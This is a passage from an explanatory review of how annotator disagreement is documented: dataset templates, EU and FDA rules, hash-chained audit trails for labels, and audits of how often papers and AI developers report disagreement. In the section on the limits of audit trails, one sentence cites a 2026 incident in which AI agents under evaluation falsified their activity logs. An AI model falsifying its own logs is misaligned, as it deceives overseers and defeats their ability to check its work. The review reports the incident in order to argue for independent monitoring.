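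Other parts of Article 10 could justify asking for more. Providers must examine their data for biases that could affect people's safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. If one group of annotators consistently disagrees with the majority, that could be evidence of such a bias. But the article also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, and a provider that regards minority answers as errors might take this as a reason to remove them.

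MLCommons says one use of Croissant's responsible-AI fields is meeting the Act's documentation requirements. A provider could use the annotation analysis field to report more than the Act expressly requires, but filling it in would not by itself prove compliance.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers can find the current dates in the consolidated text of the Act, since the 2024 version may be out of date.

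### The EU's form for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form that companies can use to meet some of these duties. The form asks how the company obtained and selected its data, including the methods and resources it used for annotation. Like the rules for high-risk systems, it covers only labelling procedures, so a company could describe how it hired people to compare chatbot answers without revealing that they disagreed on a third of the comparisons.

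The form is also not public. Companies that build on the model receive some of its contents, and regulators can request the rest. The public gets a separate summary of the training content, and the official template for that summary has no question about disagreement.

### United States guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking developers to report disagreement itself. Companies that want to sell an AI-enabled medical device often test it against a clinical reference standard, the best available answer to whether each patient has a condition. When clinicians determine that answer from scans or records, their disagreements affect the device's measured accuracy.

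In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, recommending that companies explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If the standard rests on clinicians' judgements, the company should describe the grading protocol and how it collected and adjudicated their answers. It should also assess how much clinicians disagreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. In older guidance on software that detects abnormalities in radiology images, the FDA also asks companies how they handled inconsistencies between clinicians.

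The FDA recommends that companies report disagreement among their clinicians as well as the procedures they used, but its guidance is not binding. Companies may propose another approach, and the agency can change a draft before making it final. Full submissions are also generally confidential, so patients and doctors may never see even a careful account of the clinicians' disagreements.

The difference between the FDA and the EU partly reflects their aims. The FDA wants to know whether it can trust a particular test of a particular device. The EU's documentation rules are worded generally because they cover many kinds of systems, including some that learn from records no annotator labelled, but an EU regulator who wants to know how a provider settled disputed labels will probably have to ask.

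### Records of a single moment

Completed templates usually describe a dataset or model as it stood when someone filled them in. If a developer changes the guidelines halfway through labelling, a template that contains only the final guidelines misleads readers about the earlier labels. Gebru and colleagues want each new version of a dataset to have an updated datasheet, but they do not intend datasheets for tracking versions or proving what a dataset contains. Those tasks require other evidence, such as a log of events kept during the work.

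The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before putting a system on the market and to keep it up to date. But an up-to-date description of a labelling procedure can still omit how the procedure worked a year earlier or why it changed.

Template designers want developers to start documenting early. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all the questions before collecting data, then answering each group at the relevant stage. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest drafting a data statement before collection begins and revising it often, partly because people forget the reasons for their decisions.

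In practice, developers often start their documentation late. Pushkarna and colleagues describe two teams in detail, both of which began their Data Cards after finishing their datasets. One team had built a collection of biographies for testing translation software. Writing the card led that team to agree on a definition of "perceived gender", based on gendered words in the text. It noted that some of the feedback would have been useful at the design stage.

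Pushkarna and colleagues also found that developers preferred to write cards for new datasets or new versions because so much knowledge about older versions had been lost. A developer who kept each annotator's answers can calculate kappa, a measure of agreement, years later, but can't reliably reconstruct why an annotator objected or what an adjudicator was thinking.

### The cost of longer forms

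The main objection to detailed templates is that they take time and encourage routine answers, because a team with a deadline has good reason to write as little as possible. The biographies card took about 20 hours, not counting the time the team spent rethinking the dataset. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet will always take time, and that it may reveal proprietary information or expose a company to legal risk.

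The evidence on routine answers is mostly anecdotal. Pushkarna and colleagues found that developers tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, and so carried over answers that were wrong for the new dataset. Developers also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. A reader can't tell whether "N/A" under "adjudication policy" means that nobody disagreed, that the developer had no policy or that the person filling in the form didn't know.

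The Croissant specification itself contains such a mistake. Its example entry for ROOTS, a huge collection of text for training language models, repeats the DICES-350 text word for word under "biases". That text describes safety ratings for each conversation, which ROOTS does not have. Software that checks only for empty fields would accept the entry.

Longer forms also make conflicting answers more likely. In the imaginary project in CrowdWorkSheets, the developers write that they told annotators about steps to prevent anyone from linking responses to demographic information. Later they write that they released every response with the annotator's demographics, in categories broad enough to prevent identification. The two statements may be compatible, but an annotator who had read only the first could reasonably feel misled on learning of the second.

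### How designers of templates reply

Designers answer the objection partly through wording and layout. After trying their datasheet questions with product teams, Gebru and colleagues reworded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also spread the legal and ethical questions across the form because teams tended to skip them when they were grouped together. They oppose automating the whole process because they want developers to reflect on their choices and change the dataset if necessary.

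Pushkarna and colleagues divide a topic into questions at three levels of detail. To document disagreement, a developer might first state whether several people labelled each item, then give the agreement figures, and finally explain how the team settled disputes and why. Readers who need only an overview can stop early. The researchers found that questions about reasons were the hardest to answer, because people must put unspoken knowledge into words, but also the most helpful to readers assessing risks.

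As another remedy, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend checking the answers through a mock interview, in which someone outside the project puts each question to a member of the team. An outsider who hears "we used majority vote" will probably ask what happened to the minority votes. McMillan-Major and Bender also tell developers to state explicitly when information is unknown, which is more useful than writing "N/A".

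A Data Card for a set of labelled photographs shows how reviewers' questions can help explain figures that a form alone would only record. Annotators had labelled the apparent age of people in the photographs, marking nearly 40% as "unknown". Internal reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable. Their questions led the team to find that 30% of the bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where people appear, covered less than 1% of the image, which probably explained the "unknown" labels. The team then added a section about the bounding boxes to the card.

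Díaz and colleagues add that individual developers need incentives, and suggest that conferences could use their submission rules to encourage good documentation. Such rules can ensure that developers fill in a documentation field, but reviewers would still have to read the answers.

These replies are sensible, but they are based mainly on the designers' experience with teams they advised. Pushkarna and colleagues call their evidence qualitative and anecdotal. A stronger test would be to give short forms to some teams and long forms to similar teams, then compare their answers with the original labels and guidelines.

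Developers can reduce the work of documenting disagreement by automating only the counting. In the ten-comment example, software could use the saved answers to calculate the splits, the agreement scores and each annotator's rate of dissent, with less risk of copying errors. People would then need to write only a few sentences on why D and E disagreed with the others and why the developer kept the majority label.

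## Audit trails that link a label or decision to its history

An audit trail is a log in which people and software record each event as the work happens, including the time and who or what acted. A datasheet written after a project might report only that a comment's final label is "toxic". With an audit trail, an auditor can trace that label from the annotators' separate answers through each later decision in order. The auditor can also check whether an objection came before a decision or was added afterwards.

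### From audit documents to event logs

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, described how a company could audit its own AI systems before launch. Their audit has five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), and each produces documents that together form a "transparency trail". They took the idea partly from medical device makers, who must keep a design history file covering each stage of development. They also wanted an ethics review board to document its views on each project.

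Raji and colleagues noted that documentation may be scattered across several teams or may never have been written. If it is missing, auditors can write it themselves or ask the product team to write it retroactively, but by then the reasons behind a disputed label may be lost.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, what instructions it had and who approved it. In many companies, they would have to search through configuration files, experiment records and email threads. An audit trail written during the work avoids this problem.

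### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues propose a design with three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code write an entry whenever training starts, an evaluation finishes or a new version goes live. People record human decisions in three types of entry. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, within stated limits. An attestation vouches for a fact, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives a reason, any conditions and references to supporting documents.

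The store layer only ever adds entries to the end of the log. Each entry contains a time, an actor, an event type, details, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned. It also contains two hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. The formula links each entry to the one before:

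own hash = SHA-256(content of the entry + hash of the previous entry)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the demonstration software uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

In the use layer, auditors recalculate the hashes to check for changes, then filter the log by identifier to reconstruct the history of one model or dataset. They can also compare two versions or export part of the log as evidence.

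Hashing takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured 22 microseconds per entry for a similar log. At that speed, logging five labels for each of 10,000 comments would take about a second. An audit trail takes time mainly because people have to write down their reasons.

### Adding an event for objections

Approvals, waivers and attestations all record someone allowing or vouching for something. An annotator who thinks a guideline is wrong, or a reviewer who would have blocked a release, has no separate event for recording an objection. The objection might appear in the reason given for an approval, but the person who overruled it would write that reason. Nakrani's log has the same gap, because its only event for human review is a sign-off.

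An objection event would be easy to add because the software from Ojewale and colleagues accepts custom events. Two proposals for governing AI in city planning suggest what to put in it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) defines a "disagreement log" in which remaining differences count as legitimate evidence instead of measurement error. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) provides a template for recording the disputed issue, each position, the evidence cited, what remains unresolved and which document must be updated as a result.

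For a label or a release decision, an objection entry could contain:

- the entry or draft decision that the person disputes
- the person's code and role
- the reason and any evidence
- the change the person wants

The answer to an objection should be a separate, later entry that refers to it, so that nobody can reword the objection while answering it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want the record to show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. Software could also block a dataset's release until every objection has an answer, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring an approval before some deployments. The rule should require an answer but not agreement, or one annotator could hold up every release.

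Recorded objections can also let an auditor recalculate a decision. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, give an invented example in which AI agents argue over why an air-conditioning unit failed. Their arguments give a faulty sensor a score of 0.907 and a loose damper linkage 0.839. A human reviewer rejects an argument for the sensor because it relies on a service bulletin that doesn't cover this unit's serial number. The reviewer also adds a technician's report that replacing the sensor did not help. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, which makes the linkage the higher-scoring explanation.

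The proposed record keeps the rejected argument, the reviewer's reasons and both sets of scores, so an auditor can recalculate the outcome without running the AI models again. Because Akhtar and Freeman chose the starting scores themselves, the example shows how the record works but doesn't test the method's accuracy. Their existing software overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time, and the append-only history that would prevent this is still only a proposal.

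### A log for one disputed comment

Suppose the developer in the ten-comment example had sent comment 8 to an adjudicator instead of taking a majority vote. The log might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Time (2026) | Actor | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 09:00 | Guideline editor | Publishes guidelines 1.0: mark a comment as toxic if it is likely to drive someone out of a discussion | GENESIS | 3f9a |
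| 2 | 4 March, 14:20 | Annotators A to E | Label comment 8 under guidelines 1.0. A, B and C: "not toxic". D and E: "toxic" | 3f9a | b271 |
| 3 | 4 March, 16:05 | Annotator D | Escalates the split and objects to "not toxic": the comment uses a nickname that is an insult to a local minority | b271 | 0c5e |
| 4 | 6 March, 11:30 | Adjudicator F | Rules "toxic", in answer to entry 3. Reason: two local sources confirm the insult, which A, B and C did not know | 0c5e | 88d4 |
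| 5 | 20 March, 10:00 | Release manager | Releases dataset 1.0 with comment 8 as "toxic", based on entry 4 | 88d4 | e16b |

The table puts five labels in one entry to save space. A working system would write a separate entry as each annotator submitted an answer.

Someone who has only the dataset can see only that comment 8 is labeled "toxic". An auditor with the log can also see the three-to-two vote, the guidelines in force and that the ruling went against the majority. The auditor also learns that D gave her reason almost two days before the ruling, and can look for other comments that contain the nickname. An auditor who prefers majority votes can change the label back using entry 2 alone. The log doesn't record whether A, B and C accepted the ruling, because nobody asked them.

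### How an edit breaks the chain

Suppose a manager later changes entry 2 so that all five annotators appear to have said "toxic". When an auditor recalculates that entry's hash, the result is 7d10 instead of b271. The manager could replace the stored hash with 7d10, but entry 3 would still list b271 as the previous hash. To hide the edit, the manager would also have to recalculate the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5, which would change the last hash from e16b.

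Nakrani tested this kind of check on 2,000 logs by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries, and it detected every change. However, a manager who controls the storage can recalculate the whole chain, and the new version will pass. The remedy is to keep a copy of the last hash where the manager can't change it. If the developer had published e16b with the dataset on 20 March, anyone with access to the log could see that the recalculated chain ends in a different hash.

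Removing entries from the end is easier. Suppose A adds a sixth entry on 25 March, objecting that the nickname is harmless where she lives, and someone deletes it. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain would reveal a truncated log, but a plain hash chain can't reveal the deletion alone, because the first five entries still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI assistants that view a user's screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a log with the last entries missing.

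*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which covers a memory system for AI agents, deals with this by storing the chain's length and last hash in a separate file. The file is on the same computer as the log, so someone with full control of that computer could change both. Sending the last hash to an outside timestamping service every day would be safer, although an entry added and deleted between two deliveries could still disappear unnoticed.

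The developer should correct an honest mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the wrong one and explains the correction, leaving the original in place.

### Versions of guidelines, labels and prompts

Developers can store guidelines, labels and prompts in a version control system such as Git, which keeps successive versions of a file with the author, date and a short explanation of each change. Each label also needs a version number, because an archive of guidelines doesn't show which version an annotator was using. If the developer issues guidelines 1.1 to explain the nickname, reviewers can then use the log to find every label made under version 1.0 that may need checking. Akhtar and Freeman propose this for the glossary that their AI agents use, so that when someone corrects a definition, reviewers can find the decisions that relied on the old one.

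In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, Bouzinier and Etin (2026) used versioned files to annotate six genetics papers. Each of the 95 recorded claims refers to a page and a short phrase in the source. When AI software converted an annotator's own words into a standard category, a note kept the original wording beside the new value. Reviewers marked their comments on the four manually annotated papers as disagreements (one, a factual correction), suggestions (six) or queries (five).

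Separating queries from disagreements is useful because a query can reveal an unclear category before anyone makes a mistake. But a single annotator worked on all four papers, so the project tested a way to record reviewers' doubts, not disputes between annotators.

An AI annotator's full prompt takes the place of the guidelines, and a summary is a poor substitute for it. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that kept records of AI sessions alongside the code they produced. AI-written summaries of these records left out or obscured some of the AI agent's decisions. Because full records take up a lot of space, the paper suggests compressing or simplifying older ones. A developer who does this should keep the originals for disputed items.

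### From one label to a trained model

To trace comment 8 to a finished model, an auditor needs an unbroken series of references:

1. Each label names the comment, the annotator's code and the guideline version.
2. The ruling names the labels and the objection that it settles.
3. The dataset release lists every comment with the entry that determined its label, and includes a hash of the whole file.
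4. The training run names the dataset version, the code version and any comments the developer removed or weighted differently.
5. The trained model names the training run that produced it.
6. The deployment names the model version, its prompts and its settings.

An audit trail needs more steps for preference data, because developers often use annotators' preferences to train a reward model, which they then use to train the language model. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to record how the developer collected human feedback, the resulting preference dataset and reward model, and each training run that used them.

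The standard entry has fields for a dataset, a model and a deployment, but none for a single comment or an annotator's label. The demonstration software records a dataset's version, origin and number of rows, with an optional hash. The hash can show that a file has changed, but not which annotators disagreed about a particular row. To trace individual labels, a developer would have to add identifiers for each comment and each annotator's label.

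The fourth reference is easy to overlook. Just before training, a developer may filter out comments the annotators disagreed on. Comment 8 would then be in the published dataset, but the model would not have been trained on it.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that adds tests to these links. The ledger connects an annotation or complaint to the change it led to, and connects that change to a test the developer can repeat on later versions. After the ruling on comment 8, the developer could test whether each new model recognises the nickname as an insult. If a later version fails, the developer can use the ledger to trace the test back to D's objection and see why it exists.

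### Breaks in the record between companies

Suppose the developer hires a labelling company, which passes the work to a subcontractor. The subcontractor's system holds the five answers and D's objection, but it sends the labelling company only one label per comment. The labelling company forwards the file to the developer, whose log begins the day it arrives. Every entry in that log may be accurate, but an auditor can't use it to trace comment 8 to the people who labelled it. The subcontractor may also have translated the guidelines or assigned new annotator codes without telling anyone.

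Companies may refuse to share their logs to protect trade secrets or personal data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that they exchange signed pointers instead. A subcontractor would keep its log and give the developer a reference to the relevant entry, with a hash and a digital signature that proves who issued it. An auditor with permission could later open the original entry and check that it matches the hash, while one without permission could confirm only that the subcontractor had vouched for some record. The pointer becomes useless if the subcontractor deletes its log or goes out of business, which is a reason to have a neutral third party hold a copy.

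Mushkani proposes that public bodies use contracts to make vendors supply an export of the ledger with each release, and *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* lists independent audit rights and access to update logs as contract terms. These clauses are templates for city governments, and Mushkani does not claim that any contract has used them. A contract for labelling work would also have to bind subcontractors and entitle the developer to individual answers, guideline versions and objections.

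Mushkani also reviewed the documents of four urban AI projects that had made public participation central to their work. Three projects gave only a partial account of which contributions had led to which changes, and the fourth gave none.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended. But a provider could log how its system behaves in use without keeping any history of its training labels, so the Act will not necessarily close this gap in audit trails. According to *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, the proposed delay of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 has gone ahead.

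### Truth, cause and missing conversations

A valid chain, checked against a hash held elsewhere, is strong evidence of the order of the entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were true when written. If adjudicator F never consulted any local sources and made up the reason in entry 4, the chain will still preserve that reason unchanged. Nakrani states this limit and assumes that people record events honestly.

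Developers can make it harder to falsify entries. Labelling software can log each answer as soon as an annotator submits it, and annotators can sign their answers with their own digital keys, which makes it harder for an employer to invent or backdate answers. AI annotators should not write their own logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their activity logs, and argue that the system monitoring an agent should write the record.

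A trail doesn't establish cause either. The log shows that D's objection came before the ruling, but F might have reached the same decision without it. An auditor also can't conclude that comment 8 affected the model's behaviour just because the training data included it. To find out, the developer would have to compare models trained with and without the disputed labels.

The log doesn't record conversations outside the system. A manager might telephone F on 5 March to say that the client wants fewer "toxic" labels. If staff were required to log such calls, they would mostly log the ones they don't mind others knowing about. Interviews with staff, which Raji and colleagues included in their audits, are a better remedy. The log can help an interviewer decide what to ask, such as what happened in the two days before F's ruling.

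### Objecting on the record

Annotators, like company staff, may hold back objections if they know these will be recorded. A labelling company could count how often an annotator escalates comments and stop giving her work. Mushkani warns that organisations could use participation records to penalise dissent, and recommends keeping those records separate from employment systems.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish who made a decision and whether anyone challenged it, but show the challengers' names only to an independent supervisor. As with staff surveys, this helps most if the company can't see the names either. Nobody has yet established how much audit trails deter people from speaking up, and Ojewale and colleagues leave testing whether the trails change behaviour to future field experiments. Annotators may even speak up more often if someone has to answer them.

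The number of objections is hard to interpret, because a low count can mean that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to raise them. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. For the dataset in the example, the developer could report how many comments annotators escalated and how many labels changed as a result.

Developers need to limit access to the full trail because it combines offensive comments, annotators' opinions and details of internal disputes. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and logging who looks at the records.

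An append-only log also makes it difficult to delete an annotator's answers if she withdraws her consent. The developer can keep the answers in a separate database and put only their hashes in the log, so that the log remains valid after the answers are deleted. The developer must mix a secret random number into each answer before hashing it and delete that number along with the answer. Otherwise anyone could hash "toxic" and "not toxic" and see which one matches. An auditor can no longer replay a deleted label, so the developer should log the deletion and the reason for it.

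## How completely disagreement is reported in practice

Templates and audit trails help outsiders only if developers complete and publish them. Researchers can measure completeness, the share of relevant facts that a document reports, by checking many documents against a list of those facts. They have found that authors usually say who labelled their data and how many items there were, but much less often say what happened when annotators disagreed. In some audits, researchers can't tell whether authors ignored disagreement or deliberately kept it.

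### Audits of research papers

In 2020, Geiger and colleagues examined 164 papers on classifiers trained on Twitter posts. They checked whether each paper reported who the labellers were, whether several people had labelled the same items independently and how often they agreed, and found that practice varied widely. In 2024, Klie and colleagues published an audit of 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They rated quality management as good or excellent in most papers but substandard in 30%, and found frequent mistakes in the use of agreement statistics.

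Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, covered more papers by having a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read them. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading natural language processing (NLP) conferences and one journal for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation". Of the 1,995 papers they found from 2018 to 2025, 1,603 described annotation they could analyse. They assessed each annotation task separately because one paper may describe several, such as experts labelling a dataset and crowdworkers rating a model's answers. Gemini filled in a 26-category form for each of the 2,667 tasks.

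The table gives the share of tasks for which authors reported each fact. Some of the shares are calculated from the audit's detailed counts.

| Fact | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the authors recruited annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 85.9% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 87.9% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
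| A measure of agreement | 34.5% | 42.0% | 39.8% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| A method for handling disagreement | 22.6% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |

For 637 tasks, authors named the method they used to handle disagreement. They took a majority vote in 336, held a discussion in 128, asked an expert in 56, brought in a third annotator in 35 and weighted the votes in 5. In another 63 they used a mixture of methods or something else. They kept the split as a soft label in only 14.

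The figure for agreement measures somewhat understates good practice, because the tasks without a measure include those with only one annotator per item, where there was nothing to compare. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be optimistic for the field, because authors who mention annotation in a title or abstract may describe it more carefully than others.

### A completeness score for one task

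The researchers also gave each task a score:

score = number of applicable facts reported / number of applicable facts

Suppose a team publishes the ten toxic and non-toxic comments with a short description. Five hired assistants labelled every comment for an hourly wage, Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 and the team took a majority vote. Eighteen facts apply to this task:

| When the fact applies | Reported | Missing |
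|---|---|---|
| To every task (10 facts) | Recruitment, expertise, number of annotators, number of comments, pay | Guidelines, training, language proficiency, education, any removal of poor work |
| To tasks on subjective or social topics (5 facts) | None | Age, gender, country of origin, country of residence, political orientation |
| When several people label each item (3 facts) | Name of the agreement measure, its value, majority vote | None |

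The score is 8/18, or 0.44. The scoring rules leave out the number of annotators per comment because it equals the total number of annotators, and the number of comments per annotator because readers can work it out. They also leave out the screening of crowdworkers because the team didn't use any. One rule in the paper's appendix seems to exclude adjudication from tasks like this one, which would make the score 7/17, or 0.41. That rule may be a misprint, because it would do the same for most labelling tasks.

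The table counts annotator expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, including some whose descriptions don't mention it. A coder who thinks a task needs no special knowledge can mark it as a "general language task", and this counts as reported. Such tasks make up 1,061 of the 2,667 in the audit. Authors described their annotators as having high, medium or mixed expertise in only 47% of tasks.

The score gives every fact the same weight, so it would stay at 0.44 if the team reported the annotators' ages instead of its use of a majority vote. If the team supplied all ten missing facts, the score would rise to 1, but readers still wouldn't know which comments divided the annotators or that D and E always dissented together.

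### Silence and preservation under one code

For 2,030 tasks, or 76%, Gemini chose the code "None" for the handling of disagreement. It is tempting to conclude that the authors of three tasks in four ignored the matter. But the instructions define "None" as covering tasks with "all opinions used as-is or averaged", and also make it the default when a paper contains no information. The code therefore includes tasks in which:

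- the authors wrote nothing about disagreement
- only one person labelled each item
- the authors averaged several ratings
- the authors used every annotator's answer as given, without turning the answers into a soft label

For anyone studying disagreement, the difference between the first and last of these is the most important fact about a dataset. Barring coding errors, silence accounts for at most 76%, and preservation for at least the 0.5% of tasks with soft labels. The true figures could be anywhere in between.

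The code can also penalise good practice. If the team in the example released all 50 individual answers but no majority label, a coder might choose "None". The score would then fall from 0.44 to 0.39, even though readers could now see how D and E voted.

Someone would have to reread the papers to separate these cases, because Gemini had to quote a passage to support each number it extracted but not its choice of adjudication code. A future audit could avoid the problem by using separate codes for "not stated", "one annotator per item", "averaged" and "individual answers kept", and recording whether the authors released annotator-level labels.

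The audit contains only 14 tasks with soft labels, which also limits what it can show about sensitive topics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that authors preserved the distribution of answers in 25% of rating tasks on social subjects, but that percentage represents very few tasks and apparently counts only those with a named method.

In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, Eicher and da Silva (2026) reviewed 421 studies that used language processing to analyse students' comments on teaching. They treated "not reported" as a lack of explicit evidence, not as proof that researchers had skipped a step. Researchers described their annotation procedure in 241 studies (57.2%) and reported agreement between annotators in 54 (12.8%).

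Of the 421 studies that Eicher and da Silva reviewed, 241 (57%) described annotation and 54 (13%) reported annotator agreement. Both percentages count any studies that needed no human labels. But even if all 54 studies were among the 241, only 22% of the studies that described annotation would have reported agreement. Eicher and da Silva tracked 11 facts about methods, but not how researchers settled disagreements. They decided against combining the 11 into one score because a single number could hide large differences between them. For example, 97.4% of studies described the dataset, compared with the 13% that reported agreement.

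### Evaluations and the 2022 checklist

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that, throughout the period they studied, papers that introduced datasets disclosed more about annotation than papers in which people judged a model's outputs. The evaluation papers more often omitted recruitment, pay, training and quality control. The researchers also tested what predicted whether a paper would report at least one of four things: adjudication, the removal of poor annotations, training or an agreement measure. Creating a dataset was a strong predictor, while the year of publication made little difference.

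This gap is worrying because human evaluations often support a paper's main claim. If the authors report that people preferred their model's answers to a rival's, readers need to know whether the raters were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. One possible reason for the gap is that readers scrutinize the labels in a dataset paper, while in a paper about a new model the human ratings may take up only a paragraph.

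In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced a checklist to improve reporting in papers submitted to its conferences. To estimate its effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a trend to reporting scores from before 2022, then tested whether scores jumped that year and whether the trend changed afterwards. Scores had risen steadily from 2018 to 2021. They rose a little in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and scores grew more slowly after that.

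The result doesn't prove that the checklist failed. Four years is a short period from which to project what would have happened without it, and conferences adopted it at different times. NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. Scores at two main conferences, ACL and NAACL, started low and caught up with those at a third, EMNLP, so the checklist may have helped spread existing good practice. The growing number of evaluation papers doesn't explain the slowdown, because scores for dataset papers levelled off at about the same time.

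An average score also does not show which facts authors began to report. The share of tasks with released guidelines nearly doubled between the two periods, and many more authors mentioned pay. But the share of tasks with a named method for handling disagreement rose by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The checklist may be part of the reason, because its questions about annotators cover instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review and demographics, but not agreement or adjudication.

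### Public documents from commercial developers

Companies that build large language models face no such checklist when they publish a technical report or system card. In his 2025 survey of six model families, Chalkidis put ten questions to the public documents for each family. Three concerned a model's objectives: what they were, who chose them and which took priority in a conflict. The other seven concerned human preference data:

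- how the company designed the annotation
- how it hired, selected and prepared annotators
- how it chose the prompts
- whether it filtered the data
- how much data it collected
- how it used the data in training
- whether it published the data

The answers about annotators were mostly thin, especially for newer models.

| Model family | Information about annotators |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | In 2022, OpenAI described 40 contractors, how it screened them and their location, age, gender and education, and it shared their guidelines. It gave no further details for GPT-4 and later models |
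| Anthropic's Claude | In 2022, Anthropic described its crowdworkers in the United States, including their demographics, and showed parts of their instructions. For some later models, it said in general terms that outside companies managed the workers |
| Meta's Llama | For Llama 2, Meta described tests of annotators' reading, writing and grasp of the guidelines, which may have covered only those who wrote example answers. It did not give their number or demographics |
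| Google's Gemini | Google said it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for some data work, but gave no details of screening or training |
| Google's Gemma | No information on hiring or preparation |
| Alibaba's Qwen | No information on hiring or preparation |

Early disclosures show that OpenAI selected contractors partly by how closely their judgements matched those of its own researchers, which would have reduced disagreement before data collection began. It encouraged contractors to record ties between answers, then dropped the ties when it trained the reward model. Anthropic did not select workers by agreement, but it left out comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference. People seem most likely to disagree on comparisons of these kinds. Outsiders can criticise these choices because the companies published them, but the later documents don't show whether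 the companies still make them.

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for information that meets the standards of open science. High-quality information was available only for early projects in the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and disclosure then declined sharply or stopped. Chalkidis suggests reasons besides commercial secrecy: companies now devote more of their reports to new abilities, may have little new to say about human feedback, and increasingly train on feedback from AI models.

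One person assigned all the grades, and the newest model he covered, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. A larger limitation is that none of the ten questions covers how often annotators disagreed or what the company did about it, so a company could earn a 4 on every question without reporting any agreement figures.

The same gap exists in the best-known ranking of companies' openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition replaced many indicators and made several of them stricter.

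Three of the 100 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concern data that people produced for training. They cover the five largest sources of such data, the instructions that workers received, and the workers' pay, location and labour protections. A company could meet all three without revealing anything about disagreement among annotators. An indicator on feedback concerns comments from a model's users, not annotators' preferences. The three indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, where companies tended to score poorly, according to the project's website.

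The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into answering. Only 30% of the companies contacted for the 2025 edition agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. The researchers gathered information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score may therefore mean that a company keeps its methods secret or that it didn't take the time to respond.

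In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

### How far to trust completeness scores

Coders also disagree about how completely a paper reports disagreement. To check Gemini's work, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people code each of 41 papers, which contained 72 annotation tasks, and then settled differences through discussion or a third coder. Before that, the human coders agreed only moderately, giving the same answer 79.2% of the time, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585. Gemini matched the settled answers about as well as the coders had matched each other (79.9%, with an alpha of 0.606).

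Coders agreed well on facts that authors state outright and poorly on facts that need interpretation:

| What coders looked for | Agreement between people | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agreement measure | 93.0% | 0.897 |
| Name of the agreement measure | 88.7% | 0.815 |
| How authors handled disagreement | 78.9% | 0.520 |
| Whether authors released usable guidelines | 66.2% | 0.328 |
| Whether authors removed poor annotations | 66.2% | 0.194 |

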